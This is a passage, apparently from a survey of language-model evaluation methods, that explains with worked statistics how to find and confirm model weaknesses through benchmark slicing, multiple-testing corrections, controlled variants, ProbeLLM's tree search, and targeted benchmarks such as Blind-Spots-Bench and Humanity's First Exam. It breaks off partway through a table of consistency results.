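This is good evidence that EvalTree can locate large weaknesses. The test is less informative about models on a plateau, because a fall from 70% to 14% is far easier to detect than one from 95% to 85%. Zeng and colleagues tried milder settings, but even the mildest, d = 0.5, halves the model's accuracy.

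### Testing hundreds of slices

A tree built from a large benchmark can contain hundreds of nodes. Suppose an evaluator tests 200 slices at the 5% level, and the model's true accuracy is exactly at the threshold in all of them. On average, up to about 10 slices (200 × 0.05) will still look significantly weak. This number can be lower because the number of correct answers is a whole number, so the test can't always hit 5% exactly. With 40 items per slice and a threshold of 75%, the false-alarm rate is 2.6%, which gives about five false weaknesses, each with a sensible-sounding description.

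EvalTree does not correct for this. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest choosing τ to allow for it. A lower τ does help. If a model scores 90% overall and τ is 75%, an ordinary slice will almost never fall significantly below τ. But the lower threshold also misses slices with a true accuracy of 80%, and the evaluator still doesn't know how many false weaknesses to expect among those reported.

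*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains two common corrections. The Bonferroni method limits the chance of even one false finding by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 slices, p has to be at most 0.05/200 = 0.00025. A slice of 40 items, tested against a 75% threshold, would then count as weak only if the model got 19 or fewer right.

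The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, known as the false discovery rate. The evaluator sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest and chooses an acceptable rate, q. The method then finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is no greater than

q × r / L

and reports the r slices with the smallest p-values. The table gives an invented example with 200 slices and q = 10%, in which none of the later p-values meets its limit.

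| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00025 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.00025 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.00025 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.0030 | 0.00025 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.0260 | 0.00025 | 0.0025 |

Bonferroni flags one slice and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three. Neither flags the earlier slice with 24 correct out of 40 (p = 0.026). It would pass Benjamini–Hochberg only if at least 52 other slices also passed. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, which is reasonable for a tree because a node and its children share items.

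### Confirming a weakness on fresh items

Even after correction, a slice's measured accuracy is probably lower than its true accuracy, since an evaluator picks the slice partly because the model happened to do badly on those particular items. The evaluator can check this by scoring the model on items that played no part in choosing the slice.

*Measurement Under Selection*, by Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), shows how much this can matter. They split questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark for reading long documents, into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each of 34 properties, they compared Claude Haiku 4.5's error rates on questions with and without the property. In the discovery set, 20 properties had a gap of at least 10 percentage points. They ran a permutation test on each of these, which measures how often randomly shuffling the property labels among the questions produces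 a gap at least as large.

Only one of the 20 properties, a high density of named entities, was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.008), and it was no longer significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The model's error rate was 36 points lower on items with this property, but the gap was only 5 points on the holdout set.

In their own experiment, Repantis and colleagues found a strong pattern that held up on the holdout set. The model had to find codes in linked tables, and it failed on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. They also confirmed four other slices with high error rates, but these all involved long chains too, so all five probably reflect the same weakness.

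Failing to confirm a slice is weak evidence that the model has no weakness there. In simulations with 115 to 160 items in total, Repantis and colleagues' procedure confirmed a true gap of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. The detection rate reached about 80% only when the gap was 36 points or more. The main reason is the small number of items, though the procedure's requirement of at least a 10-point gap on the holdout set also contributes.

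An evaluator can calculate in advance how many fresh items to use. If a slice's true accuracy is 60% and the threshold is 75%, a binomial test on 40 fresh items will detect the weakness only a little more than half the time, while a test on 100 will detect it more than 90% of the time. The usual 5% significance level is enough if the evaluator tests only one slice on fresh items. Testing ten slices also requires a correction for multiple tests, but for ten tests instead of 200.

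If a benchmark is large, the evaluator can hold out some of its items to use as fresh ones. Zeng and colleagues built their tree for MATH from 4,000 items and held out 1,000. They placed each held-out item in the tree by finding the nearest cluster at every level, and accuracy on the items that landed in weak nodes was generally below the threshold, as expected. Holding out items is harder once scores plateau. If a model has 19 genuine failures in 950 items, splitting the items in half leaves only about ten failures in each half, too few to find a pattern in one half and confirm it in the other. The evaluator will therefore usually have to write new items.

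### Grouping items by which models fail them

EvalTree groups items by what they are about. Another approach is to group items that the same models fail, whatever their topic. A geometry question and a coding task may belong together if both require keeping track of many conditions, even though topic labels would not connect them.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) takes this approach with 2,664 items from six benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following. Saban collected results for 18 models and kept the 1,253 items that at least one of four recent models had failed. The method represents each item by its 18 passes and fails and, with much less weight, an embedding of its text, then clusters the items. This produced 25 clusters, and GPT-5.4 named each one from five examples. Most of the clusters drew on more than one benchmark.

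To test whether the clusters help diagnose a new model, Saban left out one model at a time and built the clusters from the other 17. He then used a small number of items to estimate how the clusters rank from the left-out model's weakest to its strongest, and compared this ranking with the one from the full results. Kendall's τ (not the same τ as EvalTree's threshold) measures the agreement, and is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table compares several ways of choosing the items.

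| How the items were chosen | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across the failure clusters | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Spread across the six benchmarks | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| By item response theory | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| By uncertainty about the result | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

With 50 items, spreading them across the clusters is much better than choosing at random. Without ties, a τ of 0.81 means the two rankings agree on about 90% of pairs of clusters, compared with 67% for a τ of 0.34. But the advantage over spreading the items across the six benchmarks is smaller, and it disappears at 100 items. At 500, three of the other methods do better. The clusters are therefore mainly useful when an evaluator can run only a few dozen items.

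A more serious problem with the data is that many of the recorded failures probably reflect faulty items or faulty scoring. All four of the recent models failed 836 of the 1,253 items, and 809 of those come from two of the six benchmarks, MMLU and MBPP (a set of short Python exercises). By Saban's count, at least one of the four models failed 91% of the MMLU items and 98% of the MBPP items, yet leading models score above 90% on MMLU. The Python tests may, for example, call function names that the prompts left out, as in SWE-bench Verified.

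The results for individual clusters suggest the same thing. In a cluster about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the items, while Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, failed 52% and Llama-3 70B failed only 7%. Saban ran GPT-5.4 himself but took the Llama results from an archived leaderboard, so the gap more likely comes from differences in prompts or scoring than from a real weakness in GPT-5.4. The leaderboard also covered only three of the six benchmarks, which left 55% of the table's entries missing, and Saban filled them in with each model's average. Some clusters may therefore reflect where the data came from more than which items are difficult for the models.

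Clusters like these are also hard to describe. Saban used a second model to check the names of an earlier set of 15 clusters, and it rated only 55% of the sampled items as matching their cluster's name. Items that every model fails add little to the grouping because they share the same pattern of marks, so only their text can separate them.

*TIDE*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), combines the two approaches. A language model reads the items, without seeing any results, and proposes several ways to split them, such as by topic or type of reasoning. Every group therefore has a description from the start. TIDE then uses the models' pass/fail results to choose among the splits, favoring groups in which each model performs consistently but performance differs between models.

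Because TIDE uses the results to form its groups, an ordinary significance test on the same items would be too optimistic. Chen and colleagues avoid this by building the tree from 1,500 items of each benchmark and checking it on another 1,500. They ranked each model's weak groups by severity in both halves, and the correlation between the rankings was 0.70 or higher in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The correlation for EvalTree's groups ranged from −0.87 to 1.00. The comparison comes from TIDE's own developers, but it suggests that a weakness EvalTree finds in one sample is often more or less severe in another.

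TIDE can also find differences between models with nearly equal scores. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are one point apart overall but 19 points apart on questions about anatomical structure. Such gaps need the same caution as any other result picked from a long list. On contract law, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 77.8% and GPT-5.4 scores 88.9%. These percentages match 7 and 8 correct answers out of 9, or 14 and 16 out of 18, so the 11-point gap may be a difference of only one or two questions.

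## Searching for failures with new test items

Slice analysis can only use the items a benchmark already has. Suppose three of its 1,000 items involve converting drug doses, and a model gets one of them right. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such questions runs from about 1% to 91%. Even three failures out of three would leave doubt, because a model that is right 75% of the time fails all three in 1.6% of cases. That is often enough to cause false alarms when an evaluator tests many slices.

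An evaluator who suspects a weakness therefore has to write new test items, called probes, to check for it. The evaluator can write as many probes as a significance test requires, and can change one property at a time to see which one causes the failures.

### Hand-written tests

An influential early set of probes tested natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". But a model could get this right without understanding the grammar, by assuming that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the other one. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found that MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, had 2,158 training examples that support this shortcut and only 261 that contradict it.

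They then built HANS, a test of this shortcut and two related ones. The shortcut gives the right answer in half the items and the wrong one in the other half, as when the first sentence becomes "The actor was paid by the judge". Four models that scored well on MNLI were almost always right on the first half, but their accuracy on the second half was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could handle the vocabulary and format, since they did well on the first half, but they were answering "follows" almost regardless of the grammar.

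Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this kind of testing into a general procedure, CheckList. The evaluator draws up a table with capabilities such as vocabulary and negation as its rows, and three types of test as its columns:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple items with known answers.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as swapping one city for another in a complaint about an airline.
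- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer a known way. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet, for example, shouldn't make its sentiment score more positive.

Templates then generate many test items for each cell. Google's commercial sentiment tool failed on 76.4% of simple negated sentences such as "I didn't love the food".

These failure rates describe models from 2019 or earlier, but the test designs are still in use. McCoy and colleagues also found that adding HANS-like examples to the training data reduced the weakness, so a model may pass published probes because it has trained on similar ones. Hand-written tests also cover only the weaknesses that somebody has thought of.

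### Changing one thing at a time

Invariance and directional tests are forms of controlled variation, in which the evaluator changes one thing in an item and checks whether the answer changes as it should. In the best-known example, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems on which the best models already scored about 95%. They turned each one into a template with slots for names and numbers, and generated 50 variants from each template.

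In a separate test, the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The right total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The table shows the accuracy of five of the 25 models.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
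|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning. The results for new names and numbers only weakly support this. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. Their method does not treat 50 variants of one problem as 50 independent problems. They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder, and that this explained half of the remaining significant cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are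 not significant under a different set of statistical assumptions.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that changing the numbers in a problem also changes its mathematical constraints, so the variant may be easier or harder than the original.

The re-analysis does not cover the irrelevant clauses, which caused much larger drops. But some of these clauses are arguably ambiguous. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful reader might wonder whether the donated items count.

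Newer models still fail some tests of this kind. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests with up to five levels of severity, whereas CheckList's invariance tests are only pass or fail. Of the four models tested, the stronger ones, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, coped well with rewording, typos and changes of format. But all four dropped below 80% of their normal accuracy when the prompt included conflicting instructions, and all four tended to calculate an answer to questions with an impossible premise instead of pointing out the problem. The result for impossible premises is easier to interpret, because a model that obeys a prompt to use the wrong operation may be following instructions rather than failing at maths.

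Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) are writing GSM-Symbolic-style templates for olympiad problems. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, they report that variants can mislead GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro. They give examples of the drops in performance but no average, so we know that such failures exist but not how common they are.

Some changes to a test item should change the right answer. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) pairs 30 riddles with versions in which a few changed words remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday comes three days after Friday. A model that still mentions the horse is probably responding to the original riddle rather than the altered text. An evaluator can also use several such changes to make a family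 of variants and score the family as a whole.

A model can fail a variant by chance, even if the variant is no harder than the original item. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts a "flip" whenever a model gets the original right and the variant wrong. But a model with a 90% chance of getting each item right, whatever the wording, will flip on 10% of the originals it passes. Counting changes in both directions accounts for this. If 18 items go from right to wrong and 4 go from wrong to right, altering the items probably makes them harder for the model (p ≈ 0.004, two-sided binomial test). If the counts are 12 and 10, there is no sign that it does.

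### How ProbeLLM searches

Controlled variation starts with a guess about what might make a model fail. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates the earlier step of finding possible weaknesses. It has one language model write questions for another and uses the results so far to decide what to ask next.

ProbeLLM starts by testing the model on questions from an existing benchmark. Once the model has failed a set number of them, each failed question becomes a starting point in two search trees. The broad-search tree is used to find failures on new topics, and the local-search tree is used to find more failures close to a known one. Before generating each new question, ProbeLLM chooses one of the trees and works down it to an earlier question on which to base the new one.

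It makes these choices with a formula known as an upper confidence bound. For each branch, the score is

E/N + β √( ln(N_parent) / N )

where N is the number of questions the search has generated from that branch, E is how many of them the model failed, and N_parent is the number of questions generated from the branch's parent. The first term is the branch's failure rate so far. The second is a bonus for branches with few questions, and the exploration weight β sets its size. The search follows the branch with the highest score.

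Suppose β is 1 and the parent has 12 visits, meaning 12 generated questions. One branch has produced 6 failures in 10 questions, and the other has produced 1 in 2. Their scores are

0.6 + √(2.48/10) ≈ 1.10

0.5 + √(2.48/2) ≈ 1.61

so the search tries the second branch next, although its failure rate is lower. If the model answers the next two questions there correctly, that branch's score falls to 1.06 while the other rises to 1.11, and the search switches to the first branch. With β at 0.1, the search would have chosen the first branch from the start, with a score of 0.65 against 0.61.

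ProbeLLM then has a generator model (GPT-5.2 in the main experiments) write a question. In broad search, ProbeLLM groups all the questions so far by meaning, shows the generator a typical question from each group, and asks for one on a different topic. In local search, the generator makes a small change to the chosen question, such as replacing one of the things it mentions. The generator can search the web and run Python code to write the question and work out its answer.

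The tested model answers the new question, and GPT-5.2 compares its answer with the reference answer. ProbeLLM uses only questions with a definite correct answer, because a judge can check these more reliably than open-ended ones. After the comparison, ProbeLLM updates the counts for every branch on the path to that question and starts again.

After the search, ProbeLLM sorts the questions the model got wrong into failure modes, or recurring types of mistake. For each wrong answer, GPT-5.2 describes how it differs from the correct one. ProbeLLM combines this description with the question in a single embedding, so that failures group by type of mistake as well as by topic. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then finds dense groups and leaves out isolated failures.

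A description based only on a cluster's failures can be too broad, as in the earlier example of the classifier and the zebras. ProbeLLM therefore also uses nearby successes. It takes a few failures from the centre of the cluster and a few from its edge, and pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. A language model reads all of these and describes the failure and where it stops occurring.

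One of the resulting descriptions is that, when designing a database, the model correctly creates a separate table for authors but also leaves an author column in the table of books. Anyone who corrects an author's name then has to do it in two places. This description is specific enough to test with new items.

### What ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models on new questions generated from five benchmarks, with 100 questions for each combination of model and benchmark. The models failed between 31% and 90% of the questions. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, failed 47% of those generated from MMLU. In a separate comparison of model generations, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of failure clusters fell from 16 to 5.

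Huang and colleagues also compared ProbeLLM with two earlier automated methods. AutoDetect looks for common themes in a model's failures and writes harder questions on those themes. PAIR, a method designed to get around safety training, repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to the model's answers. The table shows the error rates for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Starting benchmark | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
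|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 45% | 35% | 75% |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46% | 38% | 90% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67% | 46% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56% | 40% | 78% |

The failures ProbeLLM found also formed clearer groups. HDBSCAN left 37% of them outside any cluster, compared with 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR. The comparison is loose, since Huang and colleagues say that the methods have different aims and that PAIR is only a reference point. The judge also scored answers on a 10-point scale for PAIR and a 5-point scale for AutoDetect, so the percentages may not measure quite the same thing.

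ProbeLLM found more clusters of failures than the original benchmarks did, but the clusters were smaller. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it found 10 clusters containing 108 failures in total, compared with 4 clusters containing 121. Some of the extra clusters may be finer divisions of the same weaknesses, so the number of clusters is weaker evidence than a test in which people saw four failures from one cluster and one from another. They picked out the odd one 93% of the time, so the failures within a cluster do seem to have something in common.

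### A search's failure rate and a failure rate in use

Grok 4.1 Fast's 47% error rate depends on how good the search is as well as how good the model is, because the search starts from questions the model failed and keeps returning to branches where it fails often. The figure therefore does not show how often the model would get wrong the questions its users ask or the questions in MMLU.

Suppose a model fails 50% of questions of one narrow type and 2% of all others, and the narrow type makes up 1% of what users ask. Users then see a failure rate of about 2.5%. If 94 of the 100 questions in a search are of the narrow type, the measured failure rate for the same model will be about 47%.

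Other search methods have also found more failures than random sampling. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), which looks for mistakes by AI meeting assistants, found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random probing. In *LPDS* (2026), error rates were almost always higher on problem variants found by a search than on random variants from the same templates.

Error rates from the search also don't rank models fairly, because each model gets different questions, chosen partly by its own mistakes. Grok 4.1 Fast's error rate was 9 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's on the questions developed from MMLU, but 7 points lower on those developed from SuperGLUE. With 100 questions per benchmark, the standard error of each rate is about 5 points before accounting for the differences between the questions.

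To estimate a model's real failure rate on one kind of question, an evaluator has to settle on a description of the weakness, end the search, and test the model on new items sampled at random from everything that fits the description. The weakness's effect on users also depends on how often they ask such questions.

As with slices, evaluators can also use the new items to check whether the weakness is real. Huang and colleagues prove that if failures cluster, a local search that tries enough variants will almost certainly find a second failure near the first. But a second failure is weak evidence of a real weakness, because a model that answers 95% of questions correctly and has no particular weakness will still fail at least one of 20 variants 64% of the time.

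### Wrong reference answers

Five annotators checked a sample of ProbeLLM's questions and judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct, so about 6 in every 100 may be wrong. GPT-5.2 failed 29 questions out of 100 on average, so wrong reference answers could account for about a fifth of its recorded failures.

The search can make this worse. A question with a wrong reference answer counts as a failure when the model answers it correctly, which raises the score of its branch and leads the search to generate more questions there. Small changes to a faulty question may well preserve the fault, so the search could produce a cluster of apparent failures that all come from one mistake by the generator.

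The choice of generator affects the results. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 37% of MMLU-based questions when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 63% when Llama 3.3 70B did. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 28% and 67%. Llama, the weaker generator, produced much higher error rates, although Huang and colleagues write that stronger generators expose more severe failures. The higher rates are probably due to Llama writing more faulty questions, so a high error rate does not necessarily mean the search was good.

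Other projects have had similar trouble. *SAGE* (2026) generates variants of existing benchmark items, and in a manual check of 350 variants, 86.6% met their intended constraints. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models behave as their documentation describes. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of its 312 automatically flagged failures, possibly because judging behaviour is harder than checking a definite answer.

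Templates written by experts can also produce wrong answers. One of Štefánik and colleagues' olympiad templates asks for m + n, where m/n is the length of a line segment in lowest terms. The published code finds the fraction by trying denominators below 1,000. The template's stated conditions allow a triangle with BC = 100, CA = 120 and AB = 43, for which the exact length is 604,900/41,041, so the code returns the wrong sum. The organisers may avoid such inputs in practice.

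An evaluator should therefore check a sample of failures from each cluster by hand before reporting that cluster. The overall rate of wrong answers is not enough, because faults may be concentrated in a few clusters.

### What the search may never find

A generator may not write questions about topics it handles badly. If it does, it may get the answer wrong in the same way as the tested model, and the judge will then record a success. These shared weaknesses are probably most likely when both models come from the same company. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, both the search agents and the leading assistant it tested came from the GPT-5.2 family. The researchers compared their judge with Claude judges to reduce this bias, but that checks only the grading, not the choice of questions. Using generators from several companies helps with both problems, as do tools such as Python, which can give a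 correct answer even when the generator could not work it out alone.

A search can also keep finding the same kind of failure. ProbeLLM's formula doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, so 50 versions of one mistake raise a branch's score as much as 50 different mistakes. Huang and colleagues suggest a better measure of success, which counts at most m failures from each failure mode. With m = 10, a search that finds 50 failures of one kind scores 10, while a search that finds 6 failures of each of five kinds scores 30. But ProbeLLM can't use this measure to guide the search, because it identifies the failure modes only afterwards. Instead, it relies on broad search for variety.

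Some software-testing researchers now directly measure the variety of failures that testing tools find. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) compares test generators by their failure rate, how many kinds of failure they cover, and how evenly they cover them. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) describes a contest in which four tools looked for questions that made a car-manual assistant leave out safety warnings. The organisers scored the tools on how effectively they found failures and how diverse those failures were.

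## What targeted tests found behind similar headline scores

A fixed set of questions aimed at suspected weaknesses can rank models, unlike the error rates from a search like ProbeLLM's, because every model answers the same questions. Two research teams published benchmarks of this kind in 2026, both made up of tasks that most people should find easy. Epoch AI instead tested models on the work its own staff do.

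### Blind-Spots-Bench

In October 2025, students on a graduate AI course at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, each had to submit five questions that looked easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong. In *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) turned the roughly 287 submissions into a benchmark of 235 questions. They removed duplicates, questions that were too hard for people and questions that models solved easily, and they reworded unclear ones. One question asks the model to repeat a number exactly 31 times. Another asks for a picture of a furnished living room in which no furniture touches the carpet.

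Of the 235 questions, 108 involve only text, 43 ask about an image and 84 ask the model to produce one. Santelmo and colleagues sorted them into three categories with 12 sub-tasks. The object-centric category includes counting and spatial reasoning. Abstract reasoning covers arithmetic, logic, graphs and puzzles with strict rules such as sudoku. The language and knowledge category tests whether models can handle individual letters, ignore irrelevant context and recall everyday facts. About 15 questions belong to more than one sub-task.

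The researchers tested 38 models, normally without tools. Each model gave four answers to each question that required text, but produced each image only once because of the cost. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers using a reference solution that lists the conditions for a correct answer and the common mistakes. It agreed with human graders on 96.6% of 88 text answers and 90.9% of 66 images.

Google makes the grader, so the researchers also checked whether it was lenient towards Google's models. It passed none of those models' wrong text answers in the sample, but there were only eight, so the true pass rate for such answers could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level.

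### The gap between open and closed models

Santelmo and colleagues' main finding is that closed models score about 10 points higher than open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They report a clear difference even between models with similar scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then combined ten text benchmarks. The table shows accuracy with standard errors for six of the models.

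| Model | Type | Text-only questions | Questions about an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 84.0% ± 3.2 | 58.7% ± 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 83.3% ± 3.2 | 66.9% ± 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 78.9% ± 3.2 | 58.1% ± 6.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 73.8% ± 3.6 | Text-only model |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 71.1% ± 3.9 | 48.3% ± 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 70.4% ± 3.8 | Text-only model |

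GPT-5.5 is 10.2 points ahead of GLM-5.2 on text. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(3.2² + 3.6²), or 4.8 points, which would put the gap at 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual 95% criterion. Comparing the models question by question would probably give a smaller standard error. But the result also depends on which models are compared, since GPT-5.4 is only 5.1 points ahead of GLM-5.2, about one standard error.

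A pattern across many models is better evidence than any single pair, though models from the same company tend to share strengths and weaknesses. The comparison with the Intelligence Index is approximate because the researchers ran models at medium reasoning effort, and the index didn't always have a score at that setting. Where it didn't, they used the average of its low- and high-effort scores, or its only score with reasoning switched on. They suggest that developers of open models may have tuned them to popular benchmarks, which is plausible but not tested in the study.

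The students' questions also went out of date quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, got 60.4% of the text questions right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, got 83.3%. The older model solved 76.9% of the questions at least once in four attempts, so a wrong answer that a student saw once may have been bad luck rather than a lasting weakness.

### Results for individual sub-tasks

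Each sub-task has 6 to 53 questions, but any one kind of model can attempt fewer, because a model that only writes text can't do the image-generation questions. The table compares three models on four sub-tasks.

| Sub-task | Questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | 16 | 87.5% | 73.4% | 60.9% |
| Counting objects in an image | 21 | 57.1% | 51.2% | 56.0% |
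| World knowledge | 13 | 76.9% | 80.8% | 69.2% |
| Puzzles with strict rules | 7 | 64.3% | 60.7% | 39.3% |

Counting is the most convincing blind spot. No model got more than 60% of the counting questions right, and the open Qwen model did about as well as the two closed ones. GPT-5.5 scored 88.6% on 22 arithmetic questions, 37 points higher than on counting. That gap is nearly three standard errors, even under the most cautious assumption, which is that a model's four answers to a question always agree. The strongest models scored even lower on recognising attributes and patterns, at 41.7%, but that sub-task has only six questions.

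Most of the differences between models are much less certain. Gemini's 14-point lead over GPT-5.5 in spatial reasoning amounts to just over two questions. Santelmo and colleagues conclude that larger models don't consistently do better. One of their examples is a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model that scored about 8 points below a much smaller version at ignoring irrelevant context. With seven questions and four attempts at each, that gap is two or three answers out of 28. The two best image generators are just as hard to rank, with 46 and 45 correct images out of 84.

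The researchers sometimes learned more from reading the failures than from the scores. When they let some of the models run Python code on the text questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 9.0 points but GPT-5.4 lost 5.3. Some models wrote correct code but made a mistake copying the question's text into it. An evaluator could test copying directly by giving models long strings to pass to a working program.

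The students and researchers judged the questions easy for people, but the benchmark has no human baseline to confirm this. The students also wrote most of their questions to defeat two particular chatbots, so they may have missed weaknesses in other models.

### How Humanity's First Exam chose its prompts

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled test, built mainly at Google DeepMind. The team started with social media posts showing new models failing at elementary tasks, then expanded the collection to a pilot set of 500 prompts, drawing also on public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams. Prompts in the first five categories, such as visual perception and basic arithmetic, often mixed several skills, so the team annotated and clustered the pilot prompts again into 23 narrower sub-abilities, such as sorting a list or following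 an arrow.

For each sub-ability, the team wrote new prompts, called seeds. Each seed had to test only that sub-ability, and at least one of five models had to fail it at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple to explain, that an ordinary person could do it, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. The team then wrote four variants of each seed, changing details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. The variants could have different correct answers, but they were meant to test the same skill at the same difficulty. At least one of seven models also had to fail each variant.

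Four people who hadn't worked on a seed then tried to solve it without a calculator or other software. The table shows how many families (a seed and its variants) remained after each step.

| Requirement | Families left |
|---|---|
| The seed met all the writing criteria | 321 |
| The team found four variants that made a model fail | 315 |
| At least three of the four people solved the seed | 251 |
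| An audit found no serious fault in the family | 136 |

The audit removed 46% of the families that had passed the human test, for faults such as ambiguity, wrong reference answers and variants that altered the task. This fits the earlier evidence that searching for items that models fail also turns up faulty ones. Three sub-abilities lost all their families. The team then dropped one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four prompts each (544 prompts in total), covering 20 sub-abilities. Of these, 79 families include images and 57 are text only. The team published 28 families and kept the other 108 private.

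### Measuring success and consistency

Kelly and colleagues gave each prompt to each model six times. Let n be the number of attempts (here 6) and c the number of correct answers. Suppose someone draws k of the n attempts at random, without putting any back. The chance that at least one of them is correct is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the chance that all of them are correct is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

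where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. With k = 1, both formulas give c/n, the ordinary accuracy. With k = 4 they soon diverge, as the table shows.

| Correct answers out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 100% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
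| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The family measures combine the four prompts. If P₁ to P₄ are their pass@k values and Q₁ to Q₄ their pass^k values, then

family pass@k = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)(1 − P₄)

family pass^k = Q₁ × Q₂ × Q₃ × Q₄

With k = 4, each involves 16 attempts, four per prompt. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 is correct, and family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are. The paper calls the difference between them the Family Reliability Gap.

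Family pass^4 is a very strict measure. If a model answers three prompts correctly every time and gets the fourth right five times out of six, it has 23 correct answers out of 24. Its accuracy is 95.8%, but its family pass^4 is only 33.3%.

### What independent errors would predict

The top five of the 18 models in the main comparison answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Some drop is inevitable, because a model has to get all 16 attempts right. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would do this with probability 0.97^16, or 61%. The leading models are therefore much more consistent than they would be if their errors were independent.

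The reason is that their errors tend to recur on the same prompts. At the other extreme, suppose a model always gets the same 97% of prompts right and the other 3% wrong, with the failures scattered at random among the families. It would then get all four prompts in a family right with probability 0.97^4, or 89%. The actual average of 85.8% is much closer to 89% than to 61%.

Kelly and colleagues use a baseline between these extremes. They take each model's measured pass^4, which reflects how consistently it answers the same prompt, and raise it to the fourth power, treating only the four prompts as independent. The table compares both predictions with the results.

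| Model | pass@1 | Prediction if all 16 attempts are independent | Prediction if the four prompts are independent | Actual family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
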